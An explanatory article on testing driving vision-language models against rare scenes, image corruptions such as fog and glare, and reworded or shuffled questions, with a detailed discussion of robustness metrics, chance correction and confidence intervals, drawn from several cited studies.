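# Robustness of driving vision-language models to rare scenes, image noise and reworded questions

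## What driving vision-language models do and how their input can change

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. General-purpose VLMs describe photographs and answer questions about them. Researchers, chipmakers and carmakers have been trying these models on images from car cameras, asking what is ahead, where it is heading and what the driver should do about it. A driving VLM is any VLM, general-purpose or specially trained, that answers questions about road scenes from camera images. A driving vision-language-action model (driving VLA) also outputs a planned path for the car, often with a written reason.

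These models are robust if their answers and paths stay correct, though not necessarily the same, when the input changes. The change may be in the scene (something rare on the road), the image (noise, fog or a dirty lens) or the wording of the question.

The main reason for putting a VLM in a car is the long tail, meaning road situations that are rare in ordinary driving and therefore in driving datasets. A network that learns by imitating recorded driving gets very few examples of a mattress in the lane. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), in which the chipmaker NVIDIA describes its own driving VLA, gives this sparseness as one reason why such networks stay brittle in dangerous situations. A VLM has already trained on billions of examples from the web. In *DriveLM* (2023), Sima, Renz and colleagues expected planning with VLMs to work better in situations that are new to driving data but that the model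 met during pretraining in an unrelated context. They had only 4,072 training frames of driving data, so nearly all of the model's knowledge of rare objects would have to come from pretraining. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea that VLMs bring common sense to driving as a hypothesis that nobody had properly investigated for degraded images.

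### From camera image to answer, and from answer to path

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general design in one line:

a = H(F(x))

Here x is the full input, F is the vision-language model, and H converts the model's output into an action a. A driving VLM that only answers questions outputs the text from F and does not use H.

The input x usually includes images from six to eight cameras around the car, plus the question or instruction. It may also include laser measurements and the car's own speed and steering angle. A vision encoder cuts each image into square patches and turns them into tokens, which are lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside words. In NVIDIA's example, an image of 448 by 280 pixels gives 32 × 20 = 640 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Halving that grid in both directions leaves 160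 tokens for the whole image, and a distant pedestrian may occupy one or two of them.

In many designs, a small bridge network then aligns the image tokens with the language model's representation of words. The language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the image tokens, the question and the answer so far. This mechanism does not guarantee that the image tokens affect the answer much. A model that has learned which answers usually follow which questions can produce a fluent reply without using the image tokens. The dependence of an answer on what the image shows is called visual grounding.

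A driving VLA needs the extra part H, and Hu and colleagues sort its designs into four groups. The first group writes the action as text or special tokens, the second calculates the numbers directly, the third scores candidate paths and picks one, and the fourth starts from random noise and refines it into a path. Sima and colleagues used the first approach. They divided the coordinates of waypoints (the positions the car should reach at set times) into 256 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the model can write a path as a short sequence of tokens.

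Alpamayo-R1 mixes two of these approaches. Its sequence starts with camera images, followed by the car's recent motion, a written reason, and a path of 64 waypoints at ten per second, or 6.4 seconds of driving. Each part depends on everything before it, so a mistaken reason can carry over into the path. In other systems, the VLM gives advice and a separate planner draws the path, so the planner can enforce physical limits and safety rules whatever the advice was.

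Driving models have to run in a moving car. The 2023 DriveLM model processed about one frame every six seconds, while NVIDIA reports a latency of 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1 in road tests. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tests only models with at most ten billion parameters because of speed and computing demands. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tests six open models with two to eight billion parameters. Much of the recent evidence comes from small models and may not apply to the largest ones.

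### The questions and the datasets behind them

Most of the tests draw on three datasets. nuScenes contains driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, with views from six cameras around the car and labels for the objects in view. DriveLM adds about 91 question-answer pairs to each of 4,871 selected nuScenes frames. Human annotators produced most of these pairs. DriveLM also has a part from CARLA, a driving simulator. BDD100K is a large and varied collection of road images with labels for weather, time of day, type of scene and objects.

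DriveLM also supplied the question types that later tests adopted. The questions follow the order in which a driver might think. Research papers call the car carrying the cameras the "ego vehicle". The examples below, adapted from the DriveLM templates, use "our car" instead.

| Type | What the question is about | Example question | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is there now, and what it is doing | What is the car in front doing? | Going ahead |
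| Prediction | What other road users will do next | Will that car be in our car's direction of travel? | Yes |
| Planning | What our car could do, safely or not | What could make our car collide with it? | Accelerating and going straight |
| Behaviour | What our car will do, as speed and steering | How will our car behave? | Going straight, driving slowly |

The correct answer to a behaviour question comes from the recording. Sima and colleagues averaged the car's movement over the following moments and assigned it to one of five speed classes and one of five steering classes. The correct answer is therefore what one human driver did, and another choice might have been just as safe.

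Answers come in several formats. The simplest is yes or no, as in "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" Gangisetty and colleagues preferred this question to "Is it raining?" because answering it requires a decision. In a multiple-choice question, the model picks from a list, such as whether the object at given coordinates is going ahead, turning left or turning right. In some datasets the answer is a number, such as a distance in metres, and anything within a margin of the correct value counts as right.

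The fourth format is free text, for example in reply to "What are safe actions for our car here?" Two good answers can share hardly any words, so researchers use another language model to grade them. In DriveLM, the grader gets the correct answer and the model's answer, but not the image, and gives a score out of 100. Xie and colleagues wrote a more detailed marking scheme, with up to 40 points for the predicted action and fewer for each of reasoning, confidence, attention to safety and clarity. The score depends a good deal on what information the grader gets. In one of their examples, the same answer scored 86 when the grader had only the correct answer for comparison, 65 once it also had the question, and 60 once it had a description of the object.

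### One street scene, three changes

For example, a car might be driving at 50 km/h on a dry city street at midday, thirty metres behind another car going the same speed. The model receives an image from the car's camera and two questions, "Is there a car ahead?" and "Is this speed safe?" The correct answer to both is yes. The original image and questions are the clean input.

Now the street itself changes when a mattress slides off a roof rack and lands in the lane between the two cars. The first answer stays yes because there is still a car ahead, but the second should become no, and a driving VLA should change its path by braking or steering around the mattress. A model that keeps the same answers and path has failed. Real rare scenes seldom come with a matching ordinary scene, so researchers mostly have to compare one set of scenes with another, and the rare set may be harder for reasons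 unrelated to rarity.

Suppose instead that the street stays as it was and the lens fogs up. This is a corruption, a degradation of the image that nobody designed to mislead the model. Mammen and colleagues produce fog by mixing each pixel with a whitish mask:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × 255 × M

where α is the opacity of the fog, which they draw between 0.4 and 0.8, and M is a patchy pattern with values from 0 to 1. Take α = 0.6 and M = 0.9. A dark car with brightness 50 becomes about 158, and the road behind it goes from 120 to about 186. The gap between car and road shrinks from 70 to 28. The car is still in the picture, only much fainter, and "Is there a car ahead?" still has the answer yes.

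It is harder to decide whether the answer to "Is this speed safe?" should change when the image does. A driver who sees less should probably slow down, and a picture taken through a fogged lens can look much like a picture of a foggy street, where slowing down is plainly right. Xie and colleagues include fog among fifteen corruptions, along with snow, darkness, water on the lens, dead cameras, motion blur and transmission errors, and treat a drop from the clean score as damage. Gangisetty and colleagues add fog, rain or snow to clear scenes and look for answers that change, since a model that never switches the headlights on in fog is not responding to the weather. The same changed answer can count against a model in the first test and in its favour in the second. Each reading is defensible for some questions but not others. Fog is a good reason to change an answer about headlights, but not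 an answer about whether a traffic light exists.

When a camera fails and delivers a black frame, a model that has only that image should answer "I cannot tell", but strict yes/no and multiple-choice tests do not allow that answer. Gangisetty and colleagues exclude unclear replies from their accuracy figures. Image damage can also lead a model to a correct answer by accident. Xie and colleagues show a motion-blurred scene for which GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, answered that our car was driving fast. They attribute the answer to the blur, but it matched the recording, and the grader gave it 100 out of 100.

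Fog can change the path that a driving vision-language-action (VLA) model plans by changing the reason the model writes. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) describes an imagined case in which a model loses sight of the car ahead in morning fog. Its written reason silently changes to keeping the lane because the road is clear, and the planned path follows that reason.

The last kind of change rewords the question while the scene and image stay the same. A paraphrase such as "Do you see a car in front?" keeps the meaning, so the answer should still be yes. A negated question such as "Is the road ahead free of cars?" reverses the meaning, so the answer should change to no. Gangisetty and colleagues wrote two paraphrases and one negated version of every question to make this comparison. A model that answers yes to all of them is consistent but wrong on the negated version, so a measure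 that only counts changed answers would count that error in the model's favor.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning takes some care. "Is there a vehicle in front?" is not quite a paraphrase of "Is there a car ahead?", because the answer would be yes if there were a bus but no car. "Is there no car ahead?" is worse, because English speakers disagree about what a bare "no" means in reply.

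### Corruptions are not attacks

These changes, such as random noise or a fog filter, are made without regard to the model, whereas an adversarial attack is designed to raise a particular model's error. The attacker usually uses the model's gradients, which show how its error responds to each pixel, to find a small change that raises the error as much as possible. The altered picture may look the same as the original to a person.

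Priyadershi and Frtunikj studied only natural degradation because fog, rain and glare occur in routine driving, while gradient-based attacks remain largely confined to academic work. They also note that safety standards for automated driving, such as ISO 21448, cover how a car copes with the conditions in which it is supposed to operate. Their results tables still list noise and fog under the heading "Attack", but this wording also appears elsewhere in the literature and readers can safely ignore it.

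A model that copes with random noise may still fail under an attack, because the attacker searches for the worst-case input, which random noise rarely produces. But a successful attack does not show how often ordinary fog would cause the same error.

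## Accuracy, absolute drop and changed answers as measures of robustness

In nearly every robustness test of a driving VLM, researchers ask a set of questions with the clean input, change the image or the wording, ask again and compare the two sets of answers. They can score this comparison in several ways, and the ranking of the models can depend on which one they use.

Take an invented test of 1,000 questions about road scenes, each with three options such as going ahead, turning left or turning right. The model gets 600 right with clean images and 500 right with fog. Matching up its two answers to each question gives four groups:

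| | Right in fog | Wrong in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Wrong when clean | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Suppose also that the model scores 58% with noise instead of fog, and 52% with glare. In the formulas below, A₀ is clean accuracy, A₁ is accuracy under change, and c is the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing (one third here).

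| Measure | Formula | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under change | A₁ | 50% | How often is the model right in fog? |
| Absolute drop | A₀ − A₁ | 10 points | How many correct answers per hundred questions does fog cost? |
| Retained share | A₁ / A₀ | 83% | How big is the foggy score compared with the clean one? |
| Drop corrected for guessing | (A₀ − A₁) / (1 − c) | 15 points | How big is the drop on a scale where guessing scores zero? |
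| Retained share above chance | (A₁ − c) / (A₀ − c) | 62.5% | How much of the model's lead over guessing survives? |
| Answer-change rate | changed answers / all answers | at least 26% | How often does fog produce a different answer? |
| Worst-case drop | largest drop over all the changes tested | 10 points (fog) | How bad is the most harmful change? |
| Severe-failure rate | share of changes with a drop above 0.1 × A₀ | 2 of 3 (fog and glare) | How many of the changes cost more than a tenth of the clean score? |

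The retained share depends on the clean score. A fall of 10 points leaves 83% of a clean score of 60%, but half of a clean score of 20%. *BRUCE* (2026), a robustness benchmark for questions about scientific images, uses the complement, 1 − A₁/A₀, which is 17% when the clean score is 60%. Readers can easily misread "17% degradation" as a drop of 17 points.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that knows nothing still scores about 33% on three-option questions. To put guessing at zero and a perfect score at one, researchers rescale accuracy:

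corrected accuracy = (A − c) / (1 − c)

*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand the arts, uses this formula because its questions have different numbers of options. In the fog example, the formula changes 60% to 40% and 50% to 25%, so the drop becomes 15 points and the model keeps 25/40, or 62.5%, of its lead over guessing. The uncorrected figure of 83% understates the effect of the fog because both scores include lucky guesses, which fog doesn't reduce.

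Some models score no better than guessing, even before the test is made harder. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from eight tests of spatial reasoning on the corrected scale. On one of them, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored −0.83 out of 100, slightly worse than guessing. Fog could hardly lower such a score further, so a small drop would not be evidence of robustness.

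The formula also assumes that the options are equally likely to be correct, which is often untrue of driving scenes. If 60% of the cars in a dataset are going ahead, a model that always answers "going ahead" scores 60% in any weather, so the chance level for that dataset should be 60% instead of the formula's 33%.

### Two flows behind one drop

Let h be the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and g the share that go from wrong to right. Then

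absolute drop = h − g = 18% − 8% = 10 points

Questions that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, do not contribute to the drop in accuracy. If fog had turned 180 answers from right to wrong and another 180 from wrong to right, the drop would have been zero even though at least 36% of the answers had changed.

The 26% in the original example is also a minimum. On the 320 questions that the model got wrong both times, it may have switched from one wrong option to another. If it always did, the answer-change rate would be 58%. When a paper publishes only the two accuracies, the bound is even weaker, and a reader can conclude from a 10-point drop only that at least 10% of the answers changed. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves that when the options of multiple-choice questions are reordered, accuracy in any two orders differs by at most the share of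 questions whose answer changes. An unchanged answer is right both times or wrong both times, so it can't contribute to the difference. The same reasoning applies to fog as long as the correct answer stays the same.

The answer-change rate also has an upper limit. When an answer changes, at least one of the two versions must be wrong, so the rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. That limit is 90% in the example but only 10% for a model that is right 95% of the time in both conditions. The limit is part of the reason accurate models look stable, but it doesn't seem to be the only one. Across 41 language models and 12 text benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models changed their answers much less often (a rank correlation of −0.95), and the pattern held even where the limit had no effect.

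A low answer-change rate doesn't mean a model is accurate. Ok and colleagues combined each model's answers to a list of options and to the same list reversed. Fewer answers changed afterwards, partly because the models kept choosing the same wrong option. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy alongside any measure of stability.

Large flows in both directions do occur in practice. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions and compared the answers of several language models with and without them. These were text-only tests, but the arithmetic is the same. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on one set of questions didn't move (+0.0 points). To see what the average hid, they calculated the change for each question separately:

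Δᵢ = accuracy on question i with the extra text − accuracy on question i without it

instability = average of |Δᵢ| over all questions

worst-tail degradation = average fall over the worst-affected 10% of questions

Each Δᵢ is an average over repeated attempts, so it can take values between −1 and 1. GPT-4.1's instability was 4.3 points and its worst-tail degradation was 19.7 points. The extra text made some questions much harder and others easier, in almost equal measure.

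Some of this movement would have happened without the made-up words. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try. This randomness always raises instability, because absolute values never cancel out. Zhang and colleagues estimated this increase by drawing two sets of answers from the unchanged questions and treating one set as if it came from changed input. They subtracted this estimate to get the figures above. A test that reports an answer-change rate for fog needs the same control, which involves asking the clean question twice and counting how many answers change.

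They also warn against treating low instability as robustness when accuracy is low. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 point on a very hard exam, but it got just 3.8% of that exam right, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

The two flows also determine how precisely a test measures the drop. For N independent questions, the 95% interval is roughly

(h − g) ± 1.96 × √[(h + g − (h − g)²) / N]

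In the example, the drop is 10 ± 3.1 points, or about 7 to 13. Someone who had only the two accuracies, and treated them as results from unrelated sets of questions, would get ± 4.3 points. Asking the same questions twice makes the test more precise because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. The interval widens as more answers change. If 180 answers changed from right to wrong and 180 from wrong to right, the drop would be 0 ± 3.7 points.

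### Shuffled options in a driving test

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, changed only the order of the answer options. They started from about 2,700 questions, each with four options, that human annotators had written about clips of real driving. The annotators wrote the questions to test how well models predict future scenes, but in this experiment every model saw the image the question was about.

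Each model answered each question several times, with the options in a new order each time. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the correct option every time. The table below covers six of the models, with the drop in accuracy and the share retained calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | One round | Every round right | Drop (points) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
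| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1% | 69.1% | 10.0 | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 66.1% | 10.1 | 86.7% |
| LLaVA-Video | 65.4% | 58.1% | 7.3 | 88.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.1% | 33.8% | 21.3 | 61.3% |
| CogVLM-17B | 53.1% | 29.3% | 23.8 | 55.2% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 24.6% | 4.6% | 20.0 | 18.7% |

The paper reports a drop of 11.1 for GPT-4o and a retained share of 44.8% for CogVLM, but neither figure matches the accuracies in the paper. Two rows for the model that Chang and colleagues trained, and for its baseline, contain smaller mismatches. None of these mismatches affects the comparisons here.

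The drops for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B differ by only 1.3 points, which could easily be sampling error with 2,700 questions. But LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps 61.3% of its score, while Qwen-VL-7B keeps 18.7%. Of the six models, Qwen-VL-7B ranks fourth by drop, ahead of LLaVA-1.5-7B and CogVLM, but last by retained share, far behind the others.

The retained share is the more informative of the two here, but Qwen-VL-7B started at 24.6%, just below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had no lead over chance to retain. Its score was also low partly because of how it phrased its answers. Chang and colleagues accepted "A" and "A: Yellow" but marked "The answer is A" as wrong, because they considered following instructions part of the task. The model may therefore have recognised more scenes than it got credit for.

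LLaVA-Video has the smallest drop and the largest retained share of the six models in the table, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost slightly more, was still more accurate after shuffling. It was right in every round on 69.1% of the questions, compared with 58.1% for LLaVA-Video.

### What the every-round rule does to guesses

A model that guesses among four options has a 1 in 4 chance of being right once. Its chance of being right n times in a row is

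(1/4)ⁿ

which is 6.3% for two rounds and 0.4% for four. *MMBench* (2023), a general test of VLMs, introduced a similar rule in which the options rotate through every position and the model must be right each time. Its developers were worried about lucky guesses, and they had also noticed that some models prefer certain option letters. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) gets the same effect by splitting a five-option question into five yes/no questions that the model must all answer correctly, which cuts the chance level from 20% to about 3%.

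The rule is good at removing luck from a score but less suited to measuring a drop, because the two accuracies being compared have different chance levels. Even if shuffling had no effect on how a model processes a question, its score would fall because its lucky guesses would fail in later rounds.

A rough calculation shows how much of the drop this could explain. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. With four options, its accuracy in one round is

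k + (1 − k)/4

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an accuracy of 55.1% gives k = 40.1%. Chang and colleagues use four rounds when they repeat the whole test. With this k, the model would answer about 40.4% of questions correctly in all four rounds. The actual figure was 33.8%, so guessing alone could account for around 15 of the 21 points lost. For GPT-4o, it could account for about 8 of the 10 points lost.

The calculation is crude. It predicts 54.0% for LLaVA-Video, which scored 58.1%. Presumably, some of the model's wrong answers reflected fixed preferences rather than guesses, so it got more answers right without guessing than the calculation assumes.

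Chang and colleagues explain the falls in accuracy in two different ways. When they set out their measures, they describe the falls as consistent with shuffling having changed the models' preferences, rather than with uniform guessing. When they discuss the results, they attribute most of the fall to random guessing and around 0.5 to 1.2 points to shuffling itself. The calculation above supports guessing as the main cause, but it doesn't account for several points of the fall in the weaker models' accuracy.

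The paper defines two measures that could separate these explanations. Let P(k) be the probability that the model gives option k in the original order, and P′(k) the probability that it gives the same option after shuffling. The flip rate is

FR = probability, over all shuffles, that the most likely option under P′ differs from the most likely option under P

and the total-variation distance is

TV = ½ × Σₖ |P(k) − P′(k)|

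The flip rate counts only changes in the top option, while the total-variation distance measures any shift in probability. If shuffling lowers the top option from 90% to 60% and raises another from 5% to 35%, the distance is 0.30 but the answer doesn't flip. If the top two options go from 40% and 35% to 35% and 40%, the answer flips with a distance of only 0.05. A model that is just guessing gives almost the same probability to every option in any order, so both measures stay near zero even though its sampled answers keep changing.

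Chang and colleagues consider comparing full distributions impractical and use repeated trials instead, so they publish no values for either measure. It would have been simpler to average accuracy over the shuffled rounds and compare that with accuracy in the original order, which keeps the chance level at 25% for both. Cai and colleagues describe both ways of scoring rotated options and found that models ranked in broadly the same order with either. If that also holds for driving questions, the every-round rule is fine for ranking models, and only the size of the drop is misleading.

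### Worst cases across many corruptions

A car camera's images can be degraded in many ways, and averaging over all of them can hide the one that makes the model fail. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) give this as their reason for focusing on drops in accuracy. They argue that the risk in deployment often comes from a few harmful changes, such as a resizing step in the image pipeline, even if most changes are harmless.

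Their main comparison covers nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The questions come from two general datasets that are not about driving. They used 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten answer options. They applied 42 types of corruption at three strengths, plus seven on/off changes such as turning the image upside down, which makes 133 altered versions of each test. Besides the worst-case drop and the severe-failure rate, they calculated the largest drop at low strength and the share of low-strength corruptions that lowered the score by no more than one point.

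Enlarging the image sixfold by interpolation caused every model's largest drop on MMBench, between 26 and 34 points. But between 64% and 91% of low-strength corruptions, depending on the model, lowered the score by one point or less.

How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Weak glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by 1.6. Saxena and colleagues suspect that blurring or stretching does more harm because it disturbs the structure inside each of the vision encoder's patches, whereas darkening mostly preserves it. They didn't test this explanation directly.

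The different measures disagree here as well:

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Worst-case drop (points) | Severe-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B, MMBench | 88.4% | 33.9 | 4.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, MMBench | 86.3% | 30.5 | 9.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMBench | 85.3% | 32.1 | 8.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMMU-Pro | 33.0% | 9.9 | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, MMMU-Pro | 40.7% | 14.5 | 12.8% |
| Molmo2-4B, MMMU-Pro | 31.8% | 5.6 | 3.8% |

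Molmo2-8B had the largest worst-case drop of all nine models on MMBench, but only 6 of the 133 versions caused a severe failure. InternVL3.5-4B had a smaller worst-case drop but 13 severe failures. Which model is more robust depends on whether the car will ever enlarge its images in the way that caused Molmo2-8B's worst drop.

The severe-failure rate depends heavily on how "severe" is defined. The threshold is a tenth of clean accuracy, which for Gemma-3-12B is 8.5 points on MMBench and 3.3 on MMMU-Pro. The model's severe-failure rate was over three times higher on MMMU-Pro, even though its worst drop was over three times larger on MMBench.

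Saxena and colleagues also counted the answers that changed in each direction. On MMBench, strong corruptions turned 6.3% of the answers from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by about 4.6 points. On MMMU-Pro, the shares were 4.5% and 2.8%, and accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. But the models had far fewer right answers to lose on MMMU-Pro, where their average clean accuracy was 36%, compared with 88% on MMBench. Strong corruptions turned about 12% of the initially right answers wrong on MMMU-Pro and 7% on MMBench, so right answers were less stable on MMMU-Pro despite its smaller drop in accuracy.

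A "flip rate" needs a stated denominator. For the same model and the same strong enlargement, the appendix gives flip rates of both 36.3% and 32.4%. The first seems to be a share of the questions the model got right before the enlargement, and the second a share of all questions. Both count only right answers that became wrong, so neither is the answer-change rate.

Two further measures from the paper compare the drop with something else. The relative corruption error divides it by visual gain, the accuracy that a model loses when it gets no image:

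relative corruption error = (A₀ − A₁) / (A₀ − accuracy without the image)

A value of 100% means that the model does no better with the corrupted image than with no image. The ratio becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, which Saxena and colleagues take to confirm that it barely relies on the images there. Its visual gain was 7.1 points, so −6.8% amounts to half a point, or two or three questions out of 532. All 133 comparisons also use the same clean run, so a few unlucky answers in that run would make every corruption look slightly helpful.

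The mean corruption error compares each model's errors with those of a reference model, the one with the lowest clean accuracy:

corruption error = model's error rates added over all strengths / reference model's error rates added over all strengths

The final score is the mean over the 49 types of change. Saxena and colleagues recommend this score for ranking models by robustness, but it mostly reproduces the ranking on clean images. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 62.9% on MMBench, meaning it made about 63% as many errors as Gemma-3-12B across these changes. It already made 63% as many errors on clean images, where its error rate was 9.3% and Gemma's was 14.7%.

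### Choosing between accuracy and the drop

Accuracy under change is a better measure than absolute drop for deciding whether a model is fit for use. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-30B and Molmo2-4B both fell to about 26% accuracy in their worst case, and Qwen3-VL-30B was well ahead when averaged over all the corruptions, at roughly 39% compared with 31%. Molmo2-4B had a much smaller worst-case drop, 5.6 points compared with 14.5, because it started with lower accuracy, so the smaller drop is not a reason to prefer it for those questions.

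The drop is the better measure of a particular change's effect. A carmaker deciding whether to fit a lens washer wants to know how many correct answers a dirty lens takes away. An accuracy of 50% with a dirty lens could be due to the dirt or to the model, but the drop can separate the two because it compares the same model on the same questions with a clean lens and a dirty one. Most long-tail scenes don't allow that comparison, and the difference in accuracy between a rare set and an ordinary one also has a wider confidence interval because the two samples are unrelated.

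The answer-change rate is most useful when nobody has labelled the correct answers, as with footage from a test fleet. It shows how often fog, for example, changes the model's answer, but not whether the new answer is worse. For a driving VLA, a similar measure is the distance in metres between the paths it plans from the clean and altered inputs.

The chance level and the confidence interval can change what any of these figures means. In the invented test, 50% accuracy in fog would be well above chance if each question had ten options, but no better than guessing if it had two. Some thresholds are also smaller than the tests can reliably measure. In Saxena and colleagues' results, a corruption counts as harmless if it lowers accuracy by no more than one point. Given how many answers changed at low strength, the 95% interval for a single drop is around ± 1.1 points on MMBench and ± 1.7 on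 MMMU-Pro, so chance could decide whether many corruptions count as harmless. Chance also affects the worst-case drop, which is the largest of 133 uncertain estimates and therefore more likely than the others to be inflated by error.

The intervals are even wider for driving datasets, because their questions are not independent. DriveLM has about 91 questions per frame, so 1,000 questions could come from as few as 11 frames. If fog hides the one important car in a frame, the model may get dozens of related questions wrong at once. The ± 3 point interval in the invented test would then be much too narrow. Researchers can get a more realistic interval by resampling whole frames or drives instead of single questions.

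## How image noise, glare and bad weather change the answers

Researchers usually make damaged images by applying a formula to clean ones. This gives them two versions of the same scene with the same correct answer, which real weather rarely provides. Besides the fog mask described earlier, Mammen and colleagues used three other formulas, with settings drawn at random for each image. In these formulas, "old" and "new" are a pixel's brightness before and after the change, from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

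| Corruption | Formula | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | new = old + α × 255 × exp(−d² / 2r²), capped at 255 | d is the distance from a random centre, r is 150 to 300 pixels, α is 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Motion blur | new = average of k neighbouring pixels in the same row | k is 15 to 34 |
| Lens occlusion | new = (1 − M) × old + M × strongly blurred value | M is 1 inside two to four random ellipses and 0 elsewhere |

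Glare completely erases one patch of the image. With middle settings (α = 1.25, r = 225), a dark car with brightness 50 turns pure white anywhere within about 210 pixels of the glare's centre, and so does the road around it. Further out, the formula adds nearly the same amount to neighbouring pixels, so the contrast between them remains. Fog, at an opacity of 0.4 to 0.8, reduces contrast across the whole image to 20% to 60% of its original level but seldom erases anything completely.

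Motion blur mostly removes narrow, upright objects. A post five pixels wide keeps a fifth of its contrast when k is 25, while a stop line across the road looks almost unchanged. Lens occlusion removes the shapes inside the ellipses but keeps their general colour, and it does not change the rest of the image.

These corruptions only roughly imitate real conditions. The fog formula ignores distance, but in real fog a far car fades before a near one. Mammen and colleagues also corrupted each image separately, so a question that uses six cameras presumably comes with six glare spots, some in directions where the sun could not be.

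### Five models and four sets of questions

Three of the five models are general-purpose: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. DriveFusionQA-4B is a VLM trained for questions about driving, and Alpamayo-1.5-10B is an NVIDIA driving VLA that can also answer questions. The questions came from four sets:

- DrivingVQA has multiple-choice questions from French driving-theory tests, with two to four options each. The researchers used 1,000 of them.
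- NuScenes-QA-mini has 1,117 questions about nuScenes scenes, such as whether an object is there, how many there are and what it is doing. The models answer in their own words, and GPT-4 helps judge whether an answer means the same as the correct one.
- STRIDE-QA Bench asks for numbers. A distance counts as right within 25% of the true value and a heading within 10 degrees. Most runs used 1,000 questions.
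- Open Spatial Reasoning has only 50 multiple-choice questions about three-dimensional positions in a single image.

The first two sets gave these accuracies:

| Question set and model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DrivingVQA** | | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 56.4% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 53.8% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2% | 54.7% | 53.6% | 53.3% | 53.5% |
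| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8% | 52.8% | 51.6% | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4% | 50.9% | 52.2% | 50.7% | 50.9% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 44.4% | 44.3% |
| **NuScenes-QA-mini** | | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
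| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |

With glare added to the images, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell by 12.6 points on NuScenes-QA-mini and rose by 0.6 on driving theory. The model and the glare formula were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the questions and their images.

Mammen and colleagues point out that NuScenes-QA-mini depends more on individual objects, counting and directions. If glare covers one of three parked cars, the correct count is still three, but only two are visible in the image. A theory question, by contrast, might be about whether overtaking is allowed, which a model can partly work out from traffic rules and the wording of the options.

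Scores on the theory questions also have less room to fall, because guessing among two to four options would already get 25% to 50% right. A model at 55.8% may be only modestly above that. The researchers did not report scores without the images, so their results don't show how much of the 55.8% depended on them.

The effect of image corruption depends on the model and the type of corruption as well as the task. DriveFusionQA-4B scored slightly higher with every corruption than on clean images, on both sets. On NuScenes-QA-mini, Alpamayo's score fell more with lens occlusion than with glare.

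### Which differences are large enough to detect

With about 1,000 questions, many of the differences in the table could be chance. Mammen and colleagues publish only the accuracies, not how many answers switched between right and wrong. For several possible values, the smallest drop that a 95% interval would separate from zero is roughly:

| Answers that switched between right and wrong | Smallest detectable drop with 1,000 questions |
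|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 points |
| 10% | 2.0 points |
| 20% | 2.8 points |
| 30% | 3.4 points |

Strong corruptions changed about 8% of answers in the MMBench results of Saxena and colleagues. The driving questions are harder, so it seems reasonable to guess that 10% to 20% of answers would change. At that rate, drops in accuracy of less than 2 or 3 points would be too small to detect.

No score on DrivingVQA fell by more than 2.2 points, and Qwen3.5-9B's rise under glare amounts to six questions out of 1,000. Scores fell in 13 of the 20 comparisons on this set and rose in five, so corruption may lower scores slightly overall, but the data don't show which corruption harms which model.

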